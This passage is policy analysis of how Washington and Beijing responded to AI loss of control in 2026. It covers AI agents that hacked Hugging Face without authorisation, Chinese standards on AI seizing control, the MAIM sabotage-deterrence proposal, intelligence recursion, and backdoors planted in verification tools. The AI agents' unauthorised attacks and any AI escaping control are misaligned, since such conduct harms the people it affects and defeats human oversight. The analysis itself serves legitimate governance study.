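Clayton described the problem in two quite different ways within two days. On 16 October he told CNBC that America faced competition in AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and that "we need to stay ahead of them". According to Asianet Newsable's report of the interview, he also warned that people could put openly released models to "nefarious" uses, and he warned about spying. His example of spying was an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, whom the FBI had charged with bugging a conference room at the company, but he did not say that a government was behind it. These concerns all involve a hostile person or state, although the force had been set up after a summer in which the most alarming attacks came from American test systems.

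The next day, on a programme hosted by Lara Trump, he said Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat" and was making frontier developers address any harm they caused, according to MeriTalk. He rejected the idea that an AI system's autonomy excuses its maker, saying of systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He used the visa applications to explain why the force was considering compulsory incident reports. But he said the government should not hold companies back from making new developments.

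In the CNBC interview he described misuse and rivalry, and on the Lara Trump programme he described a defective product. Neither description fully covers a model that its developer cannot reliably control. Product liability is based on the idea that a careful company could have prevented the harm. That was probably true of the summer's breaches but may not stay true as models become more capable. Liability is also imposed after the harm has happened. A company that expects to pay for a break-in has a reason to build a better test environment, but no court could make anyone pay adequately for a catastrophe of the kind Amodei feared.

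Kupor gave the clearest official argument against slowing down. In a CNBC interview on 12 October, he said there was "no magical kill switch", because adversaries would continue even if America stopped (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). The payoff table in the first section rests on similar reasoning, but Kupor left out the risk from a country's own models. American developers built the agents behind all the summer's breaches described here, so slower American development would have reduced that risk whatever China did.

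On other points Kupor went further than the accord. He said officials would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". Outside auditors might report to company boards, but officials would still be able to check and enforce compliance. He added that a company that believes it is releasing a product it cannot control should take its duties under existing law seriously. That remark seems to have been aimed at executives who warn of disaster while continuing to develop AI.

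### Guardrails in November, deadlines in December

Trump softened his tone after the Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections. In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast on 8 November he said, "I don't mind guardrails," and agreed to work with Democrats on safeguards. He did not want rules that would leave America in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had none. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), a Reuters report, says the level of safeguards he would accept remained unclear.

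Trump's reasons had changed less than his tone. When the interviewer, Ross Douthat, mentioned that some industry leaders put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 per cent, Trump replied that the danger was less real than people claimed and that the Justice Department could manage it. Lautier reports in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that Trump said he had told the head of one large company to be ready to go to prison. Like Clayton, he was thinking of punishing executives after something goes wrong. His new tone is also weak evidence that the breaches had persuaded him, because the worst of them were months old and he had just lost Congress.

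On 3 December, officials met the six signatories and agreed on dates for some of the accord's commitments, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Commitment of 29 September | Date set on 3 December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
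| Internal team to check the controls | Form by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent outside auditor | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord is easier to check because it sets deadlines, such as the requirement that companies hire an auditor by the end of the year. Its controls also address the kind of breach seen that summer, as they are meant to ensure that models do not enter digital systems "in unexpected ways". But the White House did not announce any consequence for missing a deadline, and nobody agreed to limit what a company may train or release.

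Congress had reacted earlier, but mostly with questions. In September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported. Democrats criticised the Super Intelligence Force as a substitute for law. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity. Trump's own plan for legislation dated from December 2025, when he asked Sacks to prepare a single federal AI law to replace state laws.

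By December the Democrats, who take over Congress in 2027, were arguing that the growth of AI required action. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that unauthorised cyberattacks by AI models had raised fears of systems that evade human control. But Trump does not want AI slowed and can veto a bill, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Any law on frontier models before 2029 will probably need his signature.

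### How the explanations fare

The breaches changed some things within three months. Loss of control became a subject for a presidential task force, the largest developers promised to watch for it, and officials told companies to report incidents and accept blame for them. The administration had shown little interest in any of this in June 2025 and again in June 2026. It still refused to slow or limit development, and in that respect its response looks like what the convenience explanation predicts. Trump and Kupor both gave competition with foreign rivals as their reason. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that treating American primacy as a national-security imperative lets the administration oppose any slowing as strategically dangerous.

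The contrast with June supports the same reading. That month, officials imposed a compulsory licence a day after Amazon's warning about Fable 5. When OpenAI's agents actually hacked a company, the administration's main response was voluntary and came ten weeks after OpenAI had identified them. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had paused some of its work by the time of the accord, and because the export powers used in June do not cover a model that misbehaves within the United States.

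The missing legal power only partly explains why the government did not require developers to report breaches. Trump could have done so under the Defense Production Act, as Biden had for safety tests. Such a rule would have placed little burden on developers and given China no advantage, so a government guided only by rivalry should have adopted it quickly. Five months after the Hugging Face attack, officials were still considering it.

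Doubt about the danger explains that delay better. Trump called the fear of AI a hoax in September and still thought it exaggerated in November, and the Czech news site iDNES.cz reports that he does not share the industry's fears and believes nobody can slow AI's development. Someone with that view would treat the breaches as accidents caused by careless companies and respond with liability and better testing. The belief may also be convenient, since a president determined to win the AI race has a strong reason to think it safe. His statements alone can't show whether he opposes restraint because he doubts the danger or the other way round.

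A more charitable reading is that Washington's response roughly matched the evidence. The agents did limited damage, and their developers contained them and fixed some of the faults. Reporting, audits and liability are sensible remedies for failures on that scale. A pause in development would address a worse danger, which the breaches made more plausible but did not show to be close. On this reading, the failure is the slow progress on compulsory reports, which are how a government would find out that the danger had grown.

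The industry-influence explanation predicted that the government would settle for voluntary promises, and it did. But some companies wanted binding rules. Anthropic asked for compulsory outside testing in June, and OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September. The president, who took his case against AI's critics to Huang's audience, gave neither company what it asked for. Nvidia and Meta would hardly have signed an accord with Anthropic that included a slowdown, so the least willing companies may have set the accord's limits.

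The existing division of responsibilities among agencies also explains some of the response. The administration gave cyber risks to the national cyber director and accountability to officials who already enforced consumer and company law, and it asked a defence official to collect the warnings. None of them had a mandate to decide whether a training run should go ahead. The force's recommendations in February will show whether officials want that to change. If they reject even compulsory incident reports, rivalry with China will be a poor explanation, because reporting incidents to Washington would not slow developers down.

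## China's stated position and the US–China talks

When Trump and Scott Kupor argued against slowing AI down in the autumn of 2026, they pointed to foreign rivals, and Trump said that China had no guardrails. Chinese officials have written about AI escaping human control since 2023, sometimes more bluntly than American officials, but they have also refused to slow down. Their conduct is relevant to the test of position, which asks whether governments with no lead to protect act more readily on loss of control than those ahead in the race. American developers still build the strongest models. Chinese models are often cheaper and by some measures just as capable, according to an Associated Press report carried by Business Standard, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

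### What Chinese officials have written about losing control

In October 2023, the month Washington tightened its chip controls, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put forward principles for governing AI worldwide in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The ministry asked developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", in a paragraph on testing AI systems by level of risk that also asked for accurate data and explainable models. It also wanted countries to work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. It gave more space to complaints about other governments, claiming an equal right for every country to develop AI and objecting to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, which evidently meant the chip controls.

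A year later, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, went into more detail. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) describes a future AI that acquires resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and ends up "attempting to seize control from humans". This risk comes last in a long list, under ethics, after discrimination and changing attitudes to work, childbirth and education. The framework has separate entries for the danger that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and for countries that restrict exports of chips and software.

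In the same document, TC260 also used "loss of control" for the more ordinary failure of AI systems in fields such as energy or traffic after improper use or an outside attack. In its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing, so it drew two senses from everyday usage. In the first, a machine stops working according to its rules or people's wishes. In the second, people lose the ability to manage it. A faulty traffic system that engineers can switch off is out of control only in the first sense. The definition used here requires both.

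TC260 published version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and made the warning more prominent. It wrote that sudden leaps in AI's intelligence could not be ruled out and might lead to AI "vying with humanity for control" (quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, in the state newspaper China Daily). The committee added a governing principle on preventing loss of control and an appendix on trustworthy AI. The appendix begins with loss of control, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The appendix calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system. For extreme situations, TC260 suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control", which are ways to stop a system at once.

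Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called it a "major leap", but he was writing on the internet regulator's website, where criticism would be surprising.

Version 2.0 also went further on misuse. TC260 warned that terrorists could learn how to make weapons from AI models that look things up in outside sources, and that openly released models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The second warning was awkward for a Chinese body, because Chinese companies are among the main publishers of open models. Sheehan and Singer find TC260's only remedy for open models unsatisfying. It was to strengthen the assessment of flaws that spread from these models to other systems. TC260 did not propose limits on open release, which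 would have hurt Chinese developers.

Some of the contrast between Chinese and Western texts comes from translation. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and is also part of the Chinese word for cybersecurity. The official English title of TC260's framework uses "Safety", but Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a note for the law firm Haynes Boone, translated it as "Security". When the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, called for a system to manage "AI security risks", as English reports put it, he could have meant theft of models, foreign attacks, AI that stops obeying people, or all three. Britain's change of its institute's name from "safety" to "security" would not show in Chinese. The word's double meaning also makes it easier for one agency to cover both safety and security.

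### Guidance and binding rules

None of these texts binds developers. Geopolitechs' analysis *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as a toolbox. It adds that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that oversees TC260, has not rushed to issue binding laws since its rules on generative AI. Sheehan and Singer wrote in October 2025 that China had adopted binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and secondarily because of concerns about privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs. They did not list loss of control among the reasons.

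Guidance can turn into rules quickly in China, however. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. By that autumn, some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, there will be five grades, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Because intelligence is a separate criterion, a very capable model could receive a high grade before it had harmed anyone, and regulators could then attach duties to that grade. They had not done so when Sheehan and Singer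 wrote. The early labelling standards mostly serve the Communist Party's older concern with information.

Chinese policy on developing AI has been much more forceful. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan called "AI Plus" to spread the technology through the economy, government and society. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance by CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, describes the result as a flywheel in which new inventions lead to new uses, which lead to more inventions. CAICT argued that industry can grow well only if a "safety core" is part of this flywheel, which makes safety a condition of growth and rarely a reason to slow it. TC260 had combined development and safety in 2024, listing "Prioritize the innovative development of AI" directly above a principle that made preventing risks the "starting point and ultimate goal". Sheehan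 and Singer conclude that Beijing currently gives development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice.

Chinese officials may still believe what they write. Sheehan and Singer think the frameworks are mainly for domestic use, which makes them better evidence of what Chinese experts think. They think so because TC260 released both during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, and did not hold the second for the United Nations General Assembly a week later. Chinese standards bodies, the most likely users, had also already acted on version 1.0. Both frameworks did come with an English translation, and TC260 presented the first as a way of carrying out the 2023 initiative, which suggests that they were also meant for foreign governments. Sheehan and Singer list, among the Party's fears, that AI could escape human control and therefore the Party's control. The Party has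 its own reason to worry about this, because it tolerates no independent power at home.

Even so, Beijing has not taken some easy steps. Requiring a shutdown mechanism in every large model would place little burden on Chinese developers and would not help American ones, but by late 2025 it was only a recommendation. The responsibilities of existing agencies explain this fairly well, because the internet regulator deals mainly with online content and most of its binding rules cover that area. Industry also has some influence. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that CAICT's own scheme of safety commitments is voluntary. The first 17 companies signed up in 2024. Britain and the United States had reached roughly the same position, with official recognition of the danger and voluntary action by companies.

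### The refusal of September 2026

On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower development, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about it. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one's interest. He wanted all sides to promote "open and inclusive development" of AI, and did not mention human control.

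Most coverage treated this as a refusal to slow down, and in effect it was one, but Guo never said that China would not slow down. Xinhua's Chinese report of the same briefing, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (吴 and 曹, 2026), includes the reporter's question, which mentioned both executives' calls for companies to slow down and Amodei's written claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. In the Chinese text, Guo objected to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", which fits the supposed threat from China at least as well as the threat from AI. Xinhua's English report leaves out the part of the question about China and attributes the executives' call to growing fears of "misuse". Neither of Amodei's two main reasons was misuse. The word may be one reporter's loose wording, but readers of the English report would not have learned that he feared losing control.

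An editorial in the state newspaper Global Times was more direct, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. Amodei had written that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, but he also wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Relations were already poor that week. American security agencies had just accused Chinese developers of using distillation to copy the abilities of Claude and GPT models, and China's Commerce Ministry had responded that the United States wanted a monopoly on AI.

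Beijing could have rejected his terms even if it agreed with him about the danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese developers would catch up with American ones in two years. If both sides halved their speed, catching up would take four years, and if chip controls also stayed in force, it might never happen. China would catch up sooner if only the US slowed down, but nobody had offered that. The refusal is therefore poor evidence that Chinese officials doubt the danger. It shows that they object to an arrangement that would keep them in second place.

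The example also shows a flaw in the test of position. In the first section's payoff table, a country too far behind to catch up loses nothing by holding back. A country close behind still hopes to take the lead, so it has about as much reason to race as the leader. China is close behind. It has no lead to protect, but it has not acted more readily than Washington.

Warning about the danger, by contrast, does no harm to the country that is behind and may help it a little. If governments ever agreed to stop training at some level of capability, the leader would reach that level first and have to stop first. A country that speaks of human control also looks responsible to other governments, and Xi has been trying to win support for a global governance framework among poorer countries. Political convenience can therefore explain Chinese warnings about loss of control as easily as American silence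 about it. But it does not explain the more technical parts of version 2.0, such as the grading scheme, which impress few diplomats and would be useful mainly to Chinese regulators.

### What each side said they had agreed

American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI in 2023, when Biden met Xi. Officials from the two countries held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues report that they also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems. That would be a much wider commitment, because an army could leave the launch decision to its president and still use AI to judge whether radar shows incoming missiles. The AI's assessment might then largely shape the president's decision.

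Trump and Xi discussed the subject again at their summit in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that a White House fact sheet announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next meeting of the dialogue was due by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Some compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. It was unclear what kinds of incident would count or what either side would tell the other.

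The two governments described the agreement differently. The White House wrote that both had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Express Tribune reported that China's statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and according to Reuters, Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term. Each government described the agreement in the way that suited it, which is harmless when they differ over a name but would matter far more if the text set limits on training.

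On 10 November Bessent gave a speech in New York about the coming summit in Shenzhen. He said the dialogue on AI was meant to protect both countries against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The two sides planned to share methods for testing advanced models before release, maintain human control of the technology and notify each other directly of serious incidents, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, which summarises a report in The Hindu. Bessent also said America had no illusions about its differences with China. Much of the speech was about trade, including plans to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction.

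Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Indian news site Rediff quotes him alongside Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". The American account is narrow and fairly concrete, while the Chinese one covers all AI but specifies no particular measures. They don't contradict each other, but a Chinese officer who read only Xinhua's sentence would not learn of any rule about military decisions.

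VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. To put it in writing, officials would have had to define which military actions are "major" and what it means for a person to be involved. The second definition matters because someone approving a hundred targets an hour is only formally involved in each decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He welcomed the understanding but argued that without clear limits, commanders under pressure would come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

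Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that week that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it". The chip controls, Beijing's main grievance, stayed in place after the talks.

### What rivals can share without helping each other

Even two governments that both fear loss of control have reasons to be careful about what they share. Bucknall and colleagues, most of them at Western universities and research institutes, examined which kinds of research on AI safety rivals could do together. They looked for four dangers:

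- joint work may make everyone's AI more capable, because some safety methods also improve performance
- it may help the rival more than oneself
- it may reveal other national secrets
- it may give a dishonest partner the chance to plant a hidden flaw

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, is an example of the first danger. It makes a model both safer and better at its work, so a government that shared such a method with a rival would also help that rival build a better product.

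Testing what a model can do, which was on Bessent's list, is one of the more sensitive topics. Testers look for ways to draw out a model's best performance. Telling a model to "think step by step" once improved its results on many tasks, for example, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Sharing such techniques could directly improve a rival's models. Tests of hacking ability are more sensitive still, because testers need to know where the country's networks are weak to judge what an AI could do to them. Anyone trying to build a dangerous ability could also use a test for it to measure their progress.

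Bucknall and colleagues judge two other areas easier. One is writing shared protocols, such as common standards for reporting incidents. These record what both sides already know, so they reveal little, although governments sometimes bend international standards to favour their own companies. The other is research on verification, or ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Confirming a claim reveals less than an open-ended investigation. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

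Verification carries risks too. Inspectors at a data centre could learn what hardware it uses and where that hardware is vulnerable, which would worry a government that feared sabotage. One side could also hide a backdoor in a jointly built tool and use it to fake compliance. The paper suggests developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Its judgements rest on reasoning and historical precedent rather than data. It considers only the risks of cooperation, leaving the benefits to later work, and does not advise governments to avoid joint testing altogether.

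Bucknall and colleagues think that evaluating the systems that monitor and control a model does not seem to carry the same risks as evaluating the model itself. Comparing methods for keeping AI under control would therefore probably be less dangerous for the United States and China than comparing tests for biological weapons or hacking. The thesis of political convenience predicts that governments will prefer to work on misuse. That often holds at home, but the reverse can be true between rivals. Each suspects the other of being the hostile state that would misuse AI, so they cannot easily discuss that threat. They can discuss terrorists and criminals, and they have previously agreed to work jointly against money laundering through cryptocurrency. But loss of control has a political advantage as a topic, because neither government has to be treated as the enemy.

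### The price of each agreement

Judged by what they would cost, the items discussed between 2024 and 2026 fall into a fairly clear order.

| Item | Form it took | Ground it would cost either side |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | Agreement between Biden and Xi, November 2024 | None |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Announced by the White House and Beijing, September 2026 | None |
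| Human control of AI in general | Bessent's speech and Xi's remark, November 2026 | None as worded |
| Channel for serious incidents | White House fact sheet, September 2026, with no definition of an incident | Little, apart from embarrassment |
| Exchange of testing methods | Plan in Bessent's speech, November 2026 | Little for tests of control systems, more for hacking and weapons |
| People involved in military decisions | Spoken agreement, November 2026 | Speed in war, if either army obeyed it |
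| Slower development | No agreement | America's lead, or China's chance to catch up |

Human control of nuclear weapons was easy to agree on because no president wants a machine to start a nuclear war on his behalf. An older precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. It could do so because both sides gained from preventing accidents and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

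The military agreement of November 2026 would be riskier to keep, since a commander who waits for a person to decide may lose to one who does not. It took the weakest form, which fits the idea that rivals avoid binding themselves when doing so could put them at a disadvantage, but the timing may have mattered too. Lawyers and officers would need more than the two months between the September summit and Shenzhen to define "major military actions". Diplomats also tend to begin with easy items whatever the subject, so the table would be in much the same order even if both governments meant to move on to harder ones.

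The incident channel would show more about their intentions, because it would be useful and cost little but needs work to function. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company took a week to work out that they were its own. If they had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing might have spent that week believing that Washington had ordered the attack. The channel could prevent such a mistake only if the American government knew about the incident, and in December 2026 federal law still did not require American developers to report one. Bucknall and colleagues also recommend agreeing on what counts as an "AI incident" and who should receive which information, and they consider this one of the easier things for rivals to do together. If the two governments have not settled these points after several meetings, the danger of leaking secrets will not be a good excuse for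 the delay.

A slowdown would need much more, because each government would have to check that the other's companies had cut back. According to Bucknall and colleagues, methods for verifying the use of computing power are at an early stage, so governments that wanted to slow down together could not yet rely on them. The methods would have to withstand physical tampering, and inspectors might also have to spot-check chip shipments. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear tests and ran a Joint Verification Experiment while they were still enemies, which helped them make progress on arms control. Joint research on verifying AI would commit neither Washington nor Beijing to slowing down, and it would give away little. The two governments did not include it among the items they announced in 2026, although their dialogue was only a few months old.

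## Proposals that treat loss of control as a security threat from a rival

Washington and Beijing have discussed human control of AI as a shared problem, but each could also see a loss of control in the other country as a threat. If a Chinese company lost control of a very capable model, the model could attack American networks as easily as Chinese ones. A government that feared this could point to a foreign source of danger, which it usually can't do when the concern is loss of control. Several authors have built security strategies on this idea or similar ones. Their proposals matter to the political explanation because a government might adopt one and still put no limits on its own developers.

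### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a full proposal of this kind. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. They name three threats to national security: rival states racing for dominance, terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control.

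Control could slip away gradually, as companies and armies come to depend on AI systems too heavily to switch them off, or suddenly, if one person released a capable agent without safeguards. The greatest concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and design their own successors. Its example is a system that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take one year. The paper argues that, with today's safeguards, anyone who ran such a process at full speed would very probably lose control of it.

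A rival has reason to stop such a project however it turns out. If the developers lose control, the rival's people are in danger along with everyone else. If the developers keep control, they may gain superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and with it weapons that the rival cannot counter. Officials can therefore accept the argument without believing strongly in loss of control, because fear of a stronger enemy would be enough. This makes the argument more persuasive to a defence ministry, but it also means that loss of control adds little to it.

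Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the great powers are already in a position to disable each other's projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. A state that discovered a dangerous project could respond in steps:

- spy on the developers' messages, phones and buildings
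- secretly corrupt the training run, or make chips fail more often
- attack data centres or their power plants openly by computer
- fire missiles at them
- threaten things that have nothing to do with AI

Training runs go wrong for many innocent reasons, so the victim of covert sabotage might never notice it. Under this proposal, missiles would probably be unnecessary, and no government would bid for dominance, because each would know that its own project could be sabotaged too.

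To keep the standoff stable, the two sides would make clear in advance which acts would bring which response, and would build their largest data centres far from cities. They would let inspectors see enough to tell an attempt to build superintelligence from a service for ordinary customers. They would also agree not to bury data centres for protection, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable. The paper favours this over a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a moratorium and nobody could check compliance. It also rejects an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a commission advising Congress proposed in 2024. China could watch the site by satellite, it argues, and would respond.

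### Whether the threat would work

The strategy fails if a state cannot detect a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spying to be easy, because one undiscovered flaw in iPhones or in Slack, an office messaging program, would expose the plans of most AI companies, and satellites can spot large data centres. But an intelligence recursion could begin on chips that a company already uses for other work, so satellite images would show nothing new. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that nobody can count AI systems as they count missiles, and that assessments of what the systems can do are often wrong. OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack, and a foreign agency would know far less.

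Faster research makes a rival's project harder to detect in time. Suppose a spy agency takes three months to notice that a rival has automated its research, and the government takes another month to decide what to do. If automation makes research ten times faster, the project will have made the equivalent of more than three years' progress in those four months. The kind of project the strategy treats as most dangerous therefore leaves the least time for sabotage.

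The threat must also be believable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) point out that cyberattacks have seldom had a large effect, even in wars involving the leading cyber powers. AI developers may also become harder to attack as they use their own models to find and fix security flaws. If sabotage stopped working, missile strikes would be the only option left. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

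Historical cases give some support to both sides. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this as a sign that leaders will contemplate such attacks, but Washington never carried one out, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the Cuban missile crisis, however, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take such a risk again if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself very rapidly.

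According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, deterrence also requires each government to already think that the other regards such projects as intolerable. Trump called the fear of AI a hoax in September 2026, so Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that he would risk a war to prevent an accident at a laboratory in Beijing. They would have more reason to think he would risk one to stop China from winning, since he had told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The deterrent would therefore guard against a rival's dominance much better than against its carelessness. It could also start a war by mistake if one side fired on a data centre, wrongly believing that the other was training a forbidden system there.

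Finally, MAIM restrains the state that makes the threat only while its own developers stay exposed to the rival. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this exposure. They would protect American laboratories against terrorists and disloyal employees, but they consider it implausible to keep out a superpower. They argue that trying could take years and would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Washington leaned toward shutting the rival out when it cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026. If a government did shut the rival out but could still sabotage the rival's projects, nothing would hold back its own companies. If political convenience explains government priorities, officials would keep the ability to sabotage the rival but would not accept exposure to it.

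Hendrycks and colleagues suggest legal duties for companies that mostly concern terrorists. They want compulsory government tests of whether a model's safeguards stop it from helping with weapons, and they suggest presuming developers partly responsible when someone uses a model to cause great harm. For loss of control, they describe precautions that a developer could take, such as limiting a model's hacking skills, cutting it off from the internet and having people review its work, though they concede that thorough review would slow development substantially. They call an intelligence recursion project "currently ill-advised", but their plan relies mainly on the fear of Chinese sabotage to stop an American one.

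Even a successful standoff might not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips to let developers train dangerous systems without giant data centres, which would leave less to sabotage. Each state might also train its AI to prevail over the other's, which could favour systems that seek power. But a standoff would give researchers time to work on control and diplomats time to negotiate. They leave open whether deterrence is worth trying, because a race could also lead to nuclear war.

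### Why a race might defeat its winner

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to support a US race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Supporters of a race assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman examine what else would follow if both assumptions were true, without defending either.

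War would become more likely. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it cancelled a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so a well-informed rival would see an American project as a mortal danger and might attack before America could finish it. America could avoid this only if China did not understand the stakes, the project stayed secret or China thought it could win. If China did not understand the stakes, it would not be racing, and America would have no reason to race either. The project is unlikely to stay secret because it would need enormous data centres. If China expected to win, it would have to be close behind, so America would not have the lead that is supposed to buy time for safety.

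Pursuing a decisive advantage would also make loss of control more likely and more damaging. Rivals can keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in ability. Such a leap leaves little time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail. If a system able to overwhelm the armies of the great powers escaped, it could also overwhelm the country that built it.

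Even if a project kept its AI system under control, whoever commanded the system, perhaps one company or a few officials, would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of their own country as over its rivals, and could use it for a coup. A hurried and secret project would therefore be a poor way to save democracy from authoritarian rule, which supporters of a race often say it would do.

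A government that accepted all this would prefer that nobody raced, even if it could race alone. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. In the first section's payoff example, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the rival does.

Fear could still start a race. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. This government considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so building looks like the smaller risk. But the 20 per cent depends on what the two governments agree to. Inspections that brought it below 10 per cent would make not building the smaller risk, even if they could still miss something.

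### Which payoffs carry the conclusion

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent people in every mental domain. They start with the payoffs that supporters of a race seem to assume, then change the payoffs for one kind of outcome at a time. The table compares their four versions with the one in *The Manhattan Trap*. Each number is the value of an outcome to one government, and the last column is derived from these numbers.

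| Version | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Racing brings more risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| A lead is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Race, unless certain that the rival will hold back |
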